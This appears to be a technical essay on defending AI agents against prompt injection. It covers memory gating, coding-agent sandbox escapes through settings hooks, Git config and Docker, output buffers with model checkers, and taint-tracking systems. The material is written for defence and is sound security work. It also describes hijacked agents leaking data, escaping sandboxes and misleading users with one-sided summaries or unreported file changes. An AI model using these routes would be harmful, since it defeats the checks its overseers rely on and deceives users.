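Here $\mathrm{DT}$ is the record of everything the system displayed for review and every decision the verifier made, and $\mathrm{Beh}$ is everything the protected model did. If two runs have the same displays and decisions, the protected model behaves the same way in both. Untrusted text can therefore influence the model only through that record. In the vendor example, the relevant part of the message would have to pass the gate before the model could act on it.

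The proof checker Lean 4 verified both theorems for runs of any length in the system's single-user core. Both theorems assume that the harness labels text correctly by source, never alters stored text and displays it faithfully. Action integrity also assumes that an acceptance reflects what the user wants. Unlike Louck's single-use authorisation, an acceptance in PerMIT remains valid for the same value and tool, whatever the amount or date, so an account approved for one deposit could receive another payment later.

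A real harness must also match the one in the proof, which can be difficult. Another defence, for example, was supposed to block outgoing mail after an agent had read untrusted text. Jiang and colleagues found that two of twenty attacks on one model got through because the search tool updated one record of the session's trust while the mail tool checked another.

PerMIT was tested on Trojan Hippo, a benchmark in which a hostile email stored in the agent's memory is meant to make the agent send the user's data to the attacker once the user mentions a sensitive topic. With a model as the verifier, no attack succeeded on any of seven models. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because at most 10% of attacks succeeded even when the gate accepted everything, a condition tested on four of the models. The verifier's judgement therefore mattered for few attacks. With twenty cases per set-up, zero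 successes are also compatible with a true success rate of up to about 14%. When those four models verified their own requests, they wrongly rejected 9% to 14% of the harmless ones.

### What discarding the store would lose

A much simpler remedy is to delete the store after each task. A poisoned note then can't reach a later task, and nobody has to track labels or approve old text. The agent remains open to attack within a single task.

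The Trojan Hippo results give an idea of how much performance on harmless tasks drops. The table shows average scores on seven groups of these tasks, with the attack success rate in brackets. The two middle rows are for a store that saves passages of text and searches them later.

| Set-up | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GLM-5 | Kimi-K2.5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 18% (0%) | 4% (0%) | 7% (0%) | 17% (0%) |
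| Searchable store, no defence | 86% (0%) | 73% (10%) | 68% (80%) | 99% (20%) |
| Searchable store, user's messages only | 81% (0%) | 62% (0%) | 63% (0%) | 87% (0%) |
| PerMIT, model verifies its own requests | 93% (0%) | 88% (0%) | 91% (0%) | 83% (0%) |

Without memory, the agents lost most of their usefulness on this benchmark. But many of its tasks need information from an earlier session, so an agent whose jobs are unrelated to each other would lose far less. PerMIT searches memory differently from the plain store, which may explain some of its higher scores.

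The harm from deleting an agent's notes depends on the task, and it is small when the agent can easily find the information again. In another experiment, Jiang and colleagues had groups of agents build shared notes on telecom support problems and then gave the notes to new agents. Completion scores rose by about 14 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 11 for Kimi-K2.5. GLM-5, which already scored about 96%, did not measurably improve. In banking tasks the notes made no detectable difference for any of the three models, probably because the agents could look up the same information in the bank's documents.

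As a compromise based on the third row of the table, the roofing assistant could keep the user's budget and preferences but fetch the firms' pages and quotes afresh each time. The harness can copy the user's messages into the store itself, so the model can't add a claim from a web page. The protection still depends on the memory system, since 10% of attacks on GLM-5 succeeded when Mem0 stored the user's messages. Users also paste in text that other people wrote, which PerMIT labels as untrusted.

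## Programs and people who trust what the agent wrote

Emptying the store after each task protects the agent's next task, but a program or person outside the sandbox may already have used something from the store. A sandbox limits only the agent's own process, not an editor that loads a settings file the agent wrote or a user who pays a bill listed in the agent's notes.

### Seven ways past the sandboxes of coding tools

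Pillar Security, an AI security company, spent several months attacking four coding tools: Cursor, OpenAI's Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) reports seven findings in four groups. In nearly all of them, the agent wrote a file or contacted a service, and a program with more permissions acted on that, so the agent didn't have to break the sandbox itself.

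Two common developer tools appear in the table. Git records the history of a project, and Docker runs programs in isolated containers.

| Group | Tool | What the agent wrote or reached | What acted on it | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project settings that work as code | Cursor | A settings file containing a command | Cursor's own automation | Fix in 3.0.0 |
| | Cursor | Git settings in a folder with an unusual name | Cursor's Git extension | Fix in 3.0.0 |
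| | Cursor | The project's own copy of the Python program | Cursor's Python extension | Fix in 3.1.2 |
| | Antigravity | A list of tasks for the editor | The editor, when the project next opened | Lower severity, no fix listed |
| Commands judged safe by name | Codex | A Git setting, through a command on the safe list | Git | Fix in 0.95.0 |
| Incomplete block list | Antigravity | The macOS application launcher | The launcher, which started a program outside the sandbox | Lower severity, no fix listed |
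| Reachable privileged service | Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI | Docker | Docker's background service | Cursor fixed it; the other two did not treat it as a bug |

Entries in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) support Pillar's account of Cursor. *CVE-2026-48124 Detail* (NVD, 2026) describes the settings-file flaw and gives the same fixed version. *CVE-2026-73217 Detail* (NVD, 2026) and *CVE-2026-73218 Detail* (NVD, 2026) cover the Python and Docker flaws. GitHub, which issued all three entries, rated the flaws' severity between 7.7 and 8.5 out of 10.

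Pillar's summary marks the Docker finding as fixed, which is true only of Cursor. Lisichkin (2026), in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes Day 2*, explains that the three teams received nearly the same report but responded differently. OpenAI agreed that the behaviour was unintended and paid for the report, but classed the finding as informational because Codex denies access to services like Docker's unless the user's settings allow it. The Gemini CLI team replied that its documentation already described the risk.

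Pillar sells software that monitors what other programs do with files an agent has written, so it has a commercial interest in presenting these flaws as one large problem. However, Lee, Kim and colleagues at KAIST, a South Korean university, had already found similar weaknesses. In *Takedown* (2025), they examined eight unnamed coding agents and ran arbitrary commands through five of them without the user's approval.

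Neither study estimates how often a real attack would succeed. In his Docker demonstration, for example, Lisichkin gave the agent its instructions directly because that is easiest to reproduce. He argues that an attacker could put them in a README file or a code comment instead. The success rate would then depend on the model, as with any indirect injection.

### Attacks that a perfect sandbox would permit

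Some of these attacks exploited mistakes in the sandbox, but others would have worked against a perfect one. A sandbox that blocked every write outside the project folder and every request to a more privileged program would have stopped the attacks through Docker and the application launcher. It would not have stopped the four attacks through project settings, because in those the agent wrote only inside the project folder, which the write-confinement rule permits.

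The settings-file attack on Cursor is the simplest example. Cursor supports hooks, which are commands that run automatically at set moments, and it loaded them from a file in the project folder. The agent could write a hook into that file, and Cursor would run it outside the sandbox without asking the user when the agent finished its turn.

In Biba's terms, let $s$ be the agent, $o$ the settings file and $h$ the part of Cursor that runs hooks. The sandbox checks that $il(o) \le il(s)$, which is true, and the ring policy lets $h$ read anything. So each step is legal if we look at it separately. But Biba's invocation axiom forbids a subject from asking a higher-ranking one to do something, and writing a command into a file that $h$ will run amounts to such a request. A safer rule would therefore count it as one. If $H(o)$ is the set of programs that take commands from $o$, the agent may write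 to $o$ only when

$$il(o) \le il(s) \quad\text{and}\quad il(h) \le il(s) \;\text{ for every } h \in H(o)$$

A designer can meet the new condition by making the file read-only for the agent, running $h$ inside the agent's sandbox so that it has no extra permissions, or stopping $h$ from acting on the file until the user approves. Pillar Security suggested two of these for the Python flaw. Cursor could turn off the automatic search that ran the project's copy of Python, or prevent the agent from changing that copy's files. Cohen and colleagues also recommend running such helper programs under the agent's own restrictions where possible.

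The hard part is knowing what belongs in $H(o)$. The hook file that Cursor loaded used the format of Claude Code, a competing product. Miner (2026), in *The Agent Stayed in the Sandbox. The Command Still Ran*, observes that as tools adopt each other's conventions, the list of files that can trigger a command grows, and nobody is responsible for the whole list.

MITRE's *CVE-2026-26268* (2026) records that a hijacked Cursor agent could write to Git's settings, including hooks that Git would later run outside the sandbox. Cursor fixed this in version 2.5 by protecting those settings. Pillar then found that the agent could create a working Git folder under a different name, which the protection didn't cover, and Cursor fixed that in 3.0.0.

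$H(o)$ also includes other agents. All eight agents that Lee and colleagues studied take standing instructions from files in the project folder, and seven add these instructions to the model's prompt without notifying the user. An agent that can edit such a file can therefore instruct a second agent that has wider permissions.

Making every settings file read-only would still leave the code itself unprotected. Developers run the programs they ask a coding agent to write, often on the same computer and with full permissions. If hostile text has led the agent to add a harmful line to an ordinary source file, the developer's next test run will execute it. Vendors can't make source files read-only because the agent has to edit them, so the developer has to review the code before running it or run it inside a sandbox too.

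I therefore agree with Pillar that "can write only inside the project" doesn't mean "can't affect the computer". But Cohen and colleagues go too far in concluding that an agent which writes other programs' future inputs "was never sandboxed in the first place". The sandbox still stops the agent from deleting the user's photographs directly, and an attack that needs a second program to run a file can fail if that program isn't installed or asks for permission.

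### Attacks that a better sandbox would stop

Antigravity's sandbox on macOS allowed every operation except those on a list of dangerous ones. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes Day 1* (Lisichkin, 2026) shows that the list missed a combination of operations that let the agent start a program through the operating system's application launcher. That program ran outside the agent's process, so the sandbox didn't restrict it.

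The alternative is to forbid everything except what the agent needs. Developers make mistakes with both kinds of list, but forgetting to permit something stops a legitimate program from working, so someone complains, while forgetting to block something causes no visible problem until an attacker finds the gap.

Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI all used the stricter approach, which blocked the route through the launcher but not the one through Docker. The sandbox restricted the agent's own process, but the agent could still send requests to Docker's background service, which can read and change the user's files. This violates Biba's invocation axiom directly, since the request doesn't have to pass through a file. The demonstrations on Cursor and Codex worked only if the user had turned on network access for the agent, so the ordinary precaution of leaving it off would have prevented them.

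The Codex finding involves both kinds of failure. Codex let some commands run without approval on the grounds that they only display information. One of them was a Git command that can also write a file when given certain options. The agent used it to change a Git setting, and another ordinary Git command then ran a program named in that setting. A sandbox that kept Git's settings read-only would have stopped the first step, but the second worked like the attacks on Cursor. Cohen and colleagues recommend that tools check the full command and its possible effects, because the name alone isn't enough to tell what it will do.

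Sandboxes can also contain programming errors. Lutra Security's *Cursor Desktop sandbox escape via agent-controlled working directory* (2026) describes one in Cursor. The sandbox gave each command write access to its working directory, but the agent could choose that directory, so a hijacked agent could write to a sensitive folder outside the project. Cursor fixed the error in version 3.0.

### Google's reply

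Google accepted both Antigravity reports as valid but lowered their severity. It considered the attacks difficult because the attacker would have to deceive the developer, or the developer would have to trust a repository (a project's shared folder of code) that contained an injection. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* reports that Google did not patch either flaw, and Miner found no fix listed in Pillar's posts in December 2026. Google did patch another Antigravity flaw in February, after Pillar reported it in January, according to CyberScoop, a security news site.

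The reply is partly persuasive for the application launcher attack, which works only if the user has turned off Antigravity's Secure Mode, which is on by default, and has chosen to let commands run without approval. Lisichkin answers that people let commands run without approval once they tire of approving requests, and that they turn on the sandbox to make this safe. But the attack through the editor's task list works even with Secure Mode on.

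Google's point about trust depends on who wrote the repository. Lee and colleagues call an attacker who controls the whole project folder a relatively strong adversary, because they can plant harmful code in the project without any help from an agent. If the developer trusts that project, the agent adds little to the danger. But an agent working on a trustworthy project may also read a malicious web page or bug report. Then the attacker controls nothing in the folder until the agent writes to it, and the developer has done nothing careless. A sandbox should protect against this, so I don't think the difficulty of the attack is a good reason to leave the flaw open, even if Google is right that few attackers will use it.

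### The user as a reader

Text the agent writes can cause harm outside the sandbox even if no program runs it. The user has authority over the agent and permissions the agent lacks, so an attacker may only need to persuade the user to act.

Suppose the two honest roofers quote £8,000 and £8,500 and the attacker quotes £11,000. If the hostile page leads the assistant to praise the attacker's materials and mention the rivals' worst reviews, the user may pay £3,000 more than necessary, even though every sentence in the comparison is true. The user could discover the bias by reading all the pages and quotes themselves, but they used the assistant to avoid that work.

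A misleading summary can also hide a harmful file. A developer who asked for a documentation change may read the agent's summary and open only the files it mentions. If the agent also changed a settings file but left it out of the summary, the developer probably won't review that file before the editor loads it. The program's own list of changed files is a better guide, because the model doesn't write it.

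A person who checks the original source may not see the attack either. Microsoft (2026) observed injection attempts in public GitHub repositories that used AI agents from several vendors. In one, the attacker put the instructions in an HTML comment, which the agent receives but a browser doesn't display.

The agent can also report that a task failed and ask the user for access to a new website, or tell the user to paste a command into a terminal. Approving the access removes that restriction, and a pasted command runs with the user's own permissions. CyberScoop quotes Lisichkin as saying that security can't rely on a person noticing something suspicious when agents follow outside instructions on their own.

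In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, 86.4% did not refuse a clearly dangerous command. Extra reviewers would help only slowly at that rate. If three such people had to approve the command and judged it independently, all three would let it through with probability

$$0.864^3 \approx 64\%$$

The experiment tested approval of commands, so we can't use its figure as the success rate of a misleading summary. I expect false or one-sided text to be harder to catch, because the testers could see the dangerous command, while a reader of the roofing notes sees an ordinary bank account number. Showing the exact value and its source, as PerMIT does, should make an approval request easier to judge.

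### Holding back output until something checks it

An operator can also put a check between the agent and everyone who relies on its output. The code-hosting site GitHub does this in Agentic Workflows, which automatically runs AI agents in response to events such as a new issue (a public bug report or request). GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains that the designers assume the agent will try to misuse whatever access it has.

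The agent can read the repository but can't change it. To post a comment or propose a code change, it places the proposal in a buffer, which GitHub calls "safe outputs". After the agent finishes, other software checks the buffer, and a separate job with write permission applies the proposals that pass. The agent never holds that permission or any passwords, so a hijacked agent can't skip the check.

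The check allows only operations that the workflow's owner has listed, and the owner can limit their number, for instance to three proposed code changes per run. It also applies fixed rules to remove secrets and unwanted content such as web addresses. According to GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)*, the system by default refuses changes to lists of a project's outside software packages, to agents' instruction files and to security settings. The owner can have it send such changes to a person for review instead.

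A language model then checks the proposals for injected instructions, leaked secrets and malicious code. According to GitHub's *Threat Detection*, nothing goes out if this check cannot be completed, for example because of a network error. If the model finds a threat, the owner's settings determine whether the system blocks the output or sends it for review, according to the product's main page.

| Check | Can catch | Can miss |
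|---|---|---|
| Permitted operations | An attempt to change something the owner never listed | A harmful comment, if comments are on the list |
| Limit on number | Hundreds of junk proposals | A single bad one |
| Removal of secrets and addresses | A key in a recognisable format | The same key in disguise, or private text with no special format |
| Protected files | A change to an agent's instructions | A weakness in an ordinary source file |
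| Second model | Suspicious code or leftover instructions | Anything that also deceives the second model |

A buffer makes all of these checks more useful because the checker can consider the agent's proposals together and reject any of them before they do damage. In Biba's terms, the buffer is untrusted and the check is an endorsement, which should raise the output's integrity level only in the respects that the check has verified. For example, a comment that passes the limits on type and number might still be false.

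The second model's value depends on how often it fails in the same cases as the first. The probability that a bad output gets past both is

$$P(\text{agent fooled}) \times P(\text{checker fooled} \mid \text{agent fooled})$$

For illustration, suppose the agent and the checker are each fooled by 5% of attacks. If their failures are independent, 0.25% of attacks get past both. If every attack that fools the agent also fools the checker, the figure stays at 5% and the checker adds nothing. GitHub uses the same AI engine for both by default, which probably brings the result closer to 5%, though an owner can choose a different one. The checker is less exposed than the agent because it examines the agent's proposals and doesn't have to read the hostile page. However, an attacker can still try to get the agent to copy a message for the checker into its output.

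In 2026, Noma Security showed how a permitted operation can do harm. InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) describes the attack, called GitLost. The targeted workflow read issues, could also read an organisation's private repositories, and replied in public comments. An attacker hid instructions in a public issue, and the agent put private data in its reply. SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes GitHub Agentic Workflows to Prompt Injection* notes that the attacker didn't need to authenticate.

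The workflow's job was to post comments, so a list of permitted operations couldn't have prevented the leak. Private text is also hard for a filter to recognise because it may look just like public text. It would be more reliable to compare who may read the source with who may read the output, as Microsoft's labels do. Once the agent has read a repository that only employees may see, a public comment fails this check whatever it contains. In March 2026, GitHub announced plans for controls based on whether information is public or private.

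GitHub can also remove text by untrusted authors before the agent starts, as described in *Example*, its guide to automated maintenance. This would keep strangers' instructions away from the agent, but it would also prevent the agent from answering strangers' questions, and some projects want an agent for that purpose.

If the roofing assistant had a similar buffer, a checker could reject a note that contained a command or a bank account number with the wrong check digits. But the attacker's account is real, so its number would pass unless the checker also had a record of where the number came from.

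## Taint tracking in language-model agents

The roofing assistant's harness could itself keep a record of where data came from, using a method called taint tracking. The harness labels each page with its source when the page arrives, then copies that label to everything the assistant makes from the page. When data from different sources is combined, the harness combines the labels too. It checks the labels at each sink, which is an operation with effects outside the sandbox, such as a payment or an email.

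Taint trackers for ordinary programs follow values through memory locations and registers. Language models have nothing as definite to follow, so the middle step, combining the labels, is the hard one.

### Denning's lattice

Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, worked out how labels should combine. The scheme has a finite set of labels, a relation $A \to B$, which means that information labelled $A$ may flow to a place labelled $B$, and an operator $\oplus$ that gives the label of a combination. If a program computes something from $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and stores it in $b$, it must satisfy

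$$\ell(x_1) \oplus \cdots \oplus \ell(x_n) \;\to\; \ell(b)$$

where $\ell$ stands for "the label of".

Denning argues that the labels in any consistent set of flow rules form a lattice, provided there are finitely many labels and a lowest one that may flow anywhere. If a program may copy $a$ to $b$ and then $b$ to $c$, it must also be allowed to copy $a$ straight to $c$, since otherwise it could get around the ban by going through $b$. If $a$ and $b$ may each flow to $c$, their combination may too, so $A \oplus B$ must be the least restrictive label that both $A$ and $B$ may flow to.

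Biba's rules for integrity and Bell and LaPadula's for confidentiality both fit this scheme, and for integrity $\oplus$ is Biba's minimum. *RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) combines the two into four labels for agents. Trusted public data may go anywhere, and untrusted private data may go only to places with that same label. The other two labels are incomparable, so data with one may not go to places with the other. If the assistant combines the user's tax return (trusted, private) with the hostile page (untrusted, public), the result is untrusted and private, so it can neither authorise a payment nor go out in a web request.

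### Explicit and implicit flows

In what Denning calls an explicit flow, the program copies data or computes with it:

```
page = fetch("roofer.example")
account = find_account_number(page)
pay(account)
```

The tracker labels `page` as untrusted on the first line and gives `account` the same label on the second. The check on the third line stops the payment because the payment tool accepts only trusted values.

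In an implicit flow, data affects which instructions run:

```
page = fetch("roofer.example")
if "work has begun" in page:
    pay(account_typed_by_user)
```

As in PerMIT's vendor example, the tool's input is trusted, but whoever wrote the page controls whether the money is sent. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of methods for tracing what agents do, concludes that unsafe behaviour "can arise from influence, not content alone".

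Denning describes a remedy proposed by Fenton, which gives the running process its own label. When the process enters a branch, it adds the condition's label to its own, and when it leaves, it returns to its earlier label. Inside the branch above, the process is labeled untrusted, so the payment fails the check even though its input is trusted.

A branch that doesn't run is harder to track. If the page doesn't say that work has begun, the program skips the third line and no check takes place, yet the absence of a payment also depends on the page. Sabelfeld and Myers (2003) explain in *Language-Based Information-Flow Security* that a tracker monitoring a single run can't feasibly determine what the other branch would have changed. To be safe, it has to keep the process's restrictive label for the rest of the run, which causes label creep. A stricter check stops the program from changing a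 public variable inside a private branch, but the program can then get stuck there, as Austin and Flanagan (2009) point out in *Permissive Dynamic Information Flow Analysis*. Denning and Denning, in *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow*, instead check the program before it runs, when a compiler can examine both branches.

### Why a model's output inherits every label

A compiler can examine both branches because they are written in the program. A language model's choice between paying and not paying comes out of arithmetic on its weights, and the harness sees only the context that goes in and the reply that comes out. If the context consists of passages $x_1, \dots, x_n$, any of them may have affected the reply $y$, including passages that the reply never mentions. The only safe label is therefore

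$$\ell(y) = \ell(x_1) \oplus \cdots \oplus \ell(x_n)$$

This label covers implicit flows as well as explicit ones, because the model decides whether to call a tool using the same context it uses to write the tool's inputs. But the reply is then added to the context for the next step, so once the label becomes untrusted, it stays untrusted for the rest of the conversation.

Suppose the roofing assistant may send web requests only from a public context, and may pay, send mail or write to a trusted notes folder only from a trusted one. Its afternoon might go like this:

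| What enters the context | Label of that item | Label of the whole context | What the assistant loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's request to compare three firms | Trusted, public | Trusted, public | Nothing |
| An honest firm's web page | Untrusted, public | Untrusted, public | Payments, mail, trusted notes |
| The same firm's mailed quote | Untrusted, private | Untrusted, private | Web requests |
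| The user's message: "Pay this firm's deposit to this account" | Trusted, private | Untrusted, private | Nothing more to lose |

The assistant refuses the payment in the last row even though the user typed the account number. It also can't fetch the other two firms' pages, so it can't finish the comparison. These restrictions apply before it has read the hostile page. It can only tell the user about one roofer, and a strict policy might forbid even that. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) gives the example of a program that fetches a web page but fails to show it to the user, because the user's screen accepts only data that the user's level of trust covers.

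In *PrISM*, Anderson (2026) placed a strict integrity tracker between an agent and its tools, which cut the worst-case attack success rate on the InjecAgent benchmark from 67.75% to 0.13%. Anderson adds that the tracker also reduced what the agent could do on its own.

### Masking what the next step doesn't need

Most of what an agent has read is irrelevant to its next step. For example, an assistant paying a deposit needs the user's last message but not the web page it read earlier. Zhong and colleagues' system, RTBAS, keeps each step's taint label low by leaving out the labels of irrelevant text.

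Before each step, RTBAS uses a screener to estimate which passages in the context are relevant. It combines the labels of those passages into a single label $\ell$, then hides every passage whose label is not allowed to flow to $\ell$. The agent chooses its next tool call using only the passages that remain. If the policy for that tool accepts $\ell$, the call goes ahead. Otherwise, the user has to confirm it. RTBAS then labels the tool's result with the combination of $\ell$ and the result's own label.

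In the roofing example, the screener should pick out only the user's message, whose label is trusted and private. RTBAS then hides the page and the quote, and the payment can go through. If the user had written "pay the account on their website", the payment would depend on the page, so $\ell$ would be untrusted and the user would have to confirm the number.

Zhong and colleagues tried two screeners. One is a second language model that identifies the relevant passages. The other measures attention in a small open model. Attention is roughly how strongly each part of the context affects the output. A trained classifier uses these measurements to decide whether each passage is relevant, and it was right 81% of the time on test data.

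That would be a poor record for a security check, but hiding the page keeps the low label correct. If the screener wrongly decides that the page doesn't matter, the agent doesn't see it and loses information it needed. A narrow implicit flow remains because the screener reads the page before choosing $\ell$, so a hostile page could influence which passages the agent sees. With four possible labels, that choice carries at most two bits per step, far too little for an instruction.

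The test used AgentDojo's 629 attack cases with GPT-4o as the agent and no user to confirm suspicious calls, so RTBAS skipped them. It stopped every attack that broke the policy. One attack did not break the policy because its text was in something the user had written, which was labeled as trusted. Under attack, the agent lost less than 1% of its usefulness with the model as screener and 3% with the attention method. Without attacks, the losses were 10% and 7.4%, respectively.

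The agent did much worse on the Slack tasks, completing only 22% of them with the model as screener and 33% with the attention method. Many of these tasks consist of reading a website and acting on what it says. No screener can help there, since the untrusted page is relevant to the task. Zhong and colleagues consider such tasks inherently unsafe without a user's confirmation. A roofing assistant that reads websites would often be given tasks like these.

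RTBAS should ask the user for confirmation less often than a system that asks before every tool call. In 37 further cases about private data, RTBAS with the model as screener asked needlessly in 8%, compared with 30% for a system that always asked. But RTBAS also roughly doubled the time and money each banking task took.

### Sending someone else to read

Another way to keep the label low is to have a different process do the reading. Zhou and colleagues have the agent write short programs in Haskell, a language in which a program's type specifies what side effects it can have. The harness runs a program only if its type fits the policy, and the LIO library tracks labels while the program runs. The policy, Biba's low-water mark, lowers the agent's privileges to those of any untrusted source it reads.

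The agent can keep its own label from falling by starting a sub-agent to read the page. The sub-agent's label falls instead, and it returns its result in a sealed container. The first agent may pass the container to a tool that can check the container's label, but if the agent opens the container, its own label falls too. The two-model design works similarly but takes all tools away from the model that reads, whereas the sub-agent here loses only the tools its new label forbids.

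With this arrangement, the roofing assistant could send one sub-agent to each firm's website and another to compare the sealed results, then hand the sealed comparison to the user. It would still be trusted when the user replied with an account number. But if the user had asked it to "pay whichever firm is cheapest", it would have to open the comparison to identify the firm, and it would then no longer be allowed to pay.

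Zhou and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo's Slack tasks, where RTBAS had done poorly. All four models resisted all 105 standard attacks even without labels, so the researchers couldn't use those attacks to test the labels. Instead, they simulated a model with no resistance. Whenever a sub-agent's input contained the attack, they deleted its real task and gave it only the text containing the attack. They ran each model through all 105 combinations of task and attack seven times.

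| Model | Attacks that succeeded without labels | With labels | Tasks completed without labels | With labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.2% | 0% | 71.2% | 47.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 37.4% | 0% | 75.8% | 42.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.5% | 0% | 75.9% | 46.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 26.5% | 0% | 67.2% | 40.0% |

The zeros are more informative than those from an ordinary benchmark because they don't depend on the models' judgement. The benchmark's scoring program initially counted 29 of the 2,940 runs with labels as successful attacks because the agent had opened a fixed web address. Zhou and colleagues corrected the count after reviewing all 29 by hand and finding no violation, since the policy blocks such a request once the agent has seen private data. The policy also kept the agents from completing between a third and nearly half of the tasks they could otherwise do.

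The same type checker can block information the model has made up, a kind of corruption that none of Biba's policies would catch. Zhou and colleagues had an agent compile bibliographies using a function that accepts only records of a special type, which the agent can get only by fetching them from a computer science database. None of its 925 citations had a wrong author, year or identifier. An ordinary agent that wrote its own citations after searching the web got 19 of 1,002 wrong. A roofing assistant could treat phone numbers the same way, accepting them only from an official register.

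### Getting out of a dead end

Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, start from the moment when an agent's label has already fallen and a tool refuses its call. They prove what the table of the assistant's afternoon suggests, that no amount of further reading can repair a label that is too low. For a call that fails because its data is too untrusted or its recipient isn't cleared, APPA offers a few ways forward:

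- Someone with authority can approve that exact call. The approval doesn't change the agent's label or carry over to the next call.
- A registered program can transform the data, for instance by removing secrets from it.
- If a tool has returned data with no label, a registered check can supply one, up to a fixed limit.

When a call is blocked, the agent receives a list of the remedies that apply. APPA also works out the label that a call would produce before running it, to try to keep the label from falling. This matters for tools that read and send in one step. In one test, a tool reads a confidential ledger and emails it to someone outside. A monitor that checked only the label as it stood before the call would approve the email and detect the confidential data afterwards.

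To read an untrusted page, the agent can create a child branch, a copy of itself with the same conversation and label. Reading the page lowers the child's label but not the parent's. The child may then fill in a form that the parent defined beforehand, with fields such as yes or no, a number within limits, or a choice from a list, but no free text.

The form keeps instructions out but lets lies in. Suppose it asks whether a roofer has a licence and what the job costs, in whole pounds up to £20,000. There are $2 \times 20{,}001 = 40{,}002$ possible answers, so the child can return at most

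$$\log_2 40{,}002 \approx 15.3 \text{ bits}$$

The form gives an attacker too little room to hijack the parent agent, but enough to report falsely that an honest firm has no licence. If the form has a field for a bank account number, the attacker can enter their own. Kravchenko and colleagues say that the form restricts the format of an answer but not its truth, and that the operator has to decide whether the parent may treat the answer as trusted. In Biba's terms, that decision is an endorsement based only on a check of the format.

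Kravchenko and colleagues ran APPA with three models on two benchmarks and recorded no successful attack in 1,320 episodes. On Bench-Corp, their own set of 20 office scenarios, agents with APPA completed 88% to 90% of the tasks. Unguarded agents completed 90% to 92.5%, but 30% to 39.5% of the attacks on them succeeded. On AgentThreatBench, a public benchmark of 24 tasks, agents with APPA completed 64.2% to 76.7% of the tasks. The episodes repeat the same 44 tasks, as the researchers acknowledge, so they are much weaker evidence than 1,320 different attacks would be.

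With one of the models, task completion on Bench-Corp fell from 88% to 56.5% without child branches and to 35.0% without the list of remedies, but attacks still never succeeded. The labels alone were therefore enough to stop the attacks, and the remedies accounted for most of the completed tasks.

### Holding an action until there is more evidence

All of these systems decide whether to allow an action when the agent proposes it. Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *KAIROS*, argue that this is often too early. In their example, an agent setting up a code repository follows a web guide that tells it to install a Git hook. Many honest guides do the same, so the attack becomes apparent only when the hook runs and tries to send the user's private key to a stranger.

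Kairos runs the agent in a small virtual machine and examines every file change and network request that leaves it, whether it comes from a tool call or from a script the agent wrote. It can do three things with each:

- It refuses the action if the operator has forbidden it outright.
- It releases the action if the values that steer it, such as the recipient or the command, came from a trusted source and the destination may receive the data.
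- It holds anything else.

The agent keeps working while Kairos holds an action. A held file change goes to a temporary copy that only the agent can see, and for a held message the agent gets a stand-in reply. A request to fetch a page can't be held, because the agent needs the contents, so Kairos allows or blocks it immediately. Before any held action takes permanent effect, a second language model reads the record of what happened and releases or discards the action. In the example, Kairos blocks the hook's attempt to send the key, and the second model then discards the hook.

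Kairos avoids tainting everything because it labels individual values instead of the whole context. It trusts a value that matches one from a trusted source, ignoring capitalization and spaces. For example, it trusts an account number that the user typed but not one that appears only on a web page. Hempel and colleagues say that carrying every label forward would have made Kairos hold nearly everything after the first untrusted read.

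Kairos was tested on AgentDojo and two harder successors. AgentDyn has open-ended tasks, and AutoDojo has an attacker that rewrites its injections over six rounds. In each table cell, the results without Kairos come first.

| Benchmark and agent | Attack success | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4.1 | 47.0% → 2.7% | 82.7% → 85.1% | 59.8% → 69.5% |
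| AgentDyn, GPT-4o | 37.8% → 1.7% | 53.3% → 51.7% | 55.5% → 37.1% |
| AutoDojo, GPT-4o-mini | 52.4% → 8.8% | 66.7% → 65.3% | Not reported |

When Hempel and colleagues refused every held action on AgentDojo instead of asking the second model, attack success barely changed, but the agent completed only 42.7% of its ordinary tasks. About half of what it could otherwise do therefore depended on held actions. Holding actions reduced usefulness more on longer tasks. On AgentDyn, tasks that continued past one held action kept 90% of their usefulness, and tasks that continued past two or more kept 62%.

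The attacks that still worked on AutoDojo targeted tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow a document. "Pay the deposit as the quote explains" would be such a task. In these cases, the second model wrongly treated the document's instructions as the user's. Hempel and colleagues note that the attacker could see only whether each attempt had worked, so a better-informed one might do better. The benchmarks also simulate their tools, so they tested Kairos's decisions but not the boundary around a real virtual machine.

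Matching values also has a theoretical drawback, because it gives up the coarse label's protection against implicit flows, which Hempel and colleagues leave outside their threat model. A false page could therefore still trigger the payment in the second three-line program above.

### Following influence as well as text

Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026) address implicit flows in *Ghost in the Agent*. They argue that a tracker for agents has to follow untrusted text when the model rewords it, when it changes the model's decision without appearing in the result, and when the agent stores it and uses it in a later session. Their tracker, NeuroTaint, examines the record of a finished run and checks whether an untrusted source contributed to each sensitive action.

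NeuroTaint first runs tests that take little compute. When a page arrives, it can add a unique code to the end, and if the code turns up in an email, text from the page must have reached the email. It also looks for strings of characters that the two texts share. To catch rewording, it converts both texts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and measures how close they are. It compares the whole page first and then each piece, in case a long document contains one hostile sentence. To keep track of untrusted text in memory, it saves taint labels with the agent's notes and restores them in the next session.

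If none of this finds a link, NeuroTaint tests for influence by replacing the page in the record with neutral text, such as a message that the search found nothing, and asking a language model whether the agent would still have taken the action. If the answer is no, NeuroTaint reports an implicit flow.

Cai and colleagues built a benchmark of 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks. Untrusted data reaches or influences a sensitive action in half of the scenarios.

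| | Flows found, of 200 | False alarms, of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| NeuroTaint | 187 | 16 |
| Their version of FIDES, which tracks labels along tool paths | 108 | 106 |

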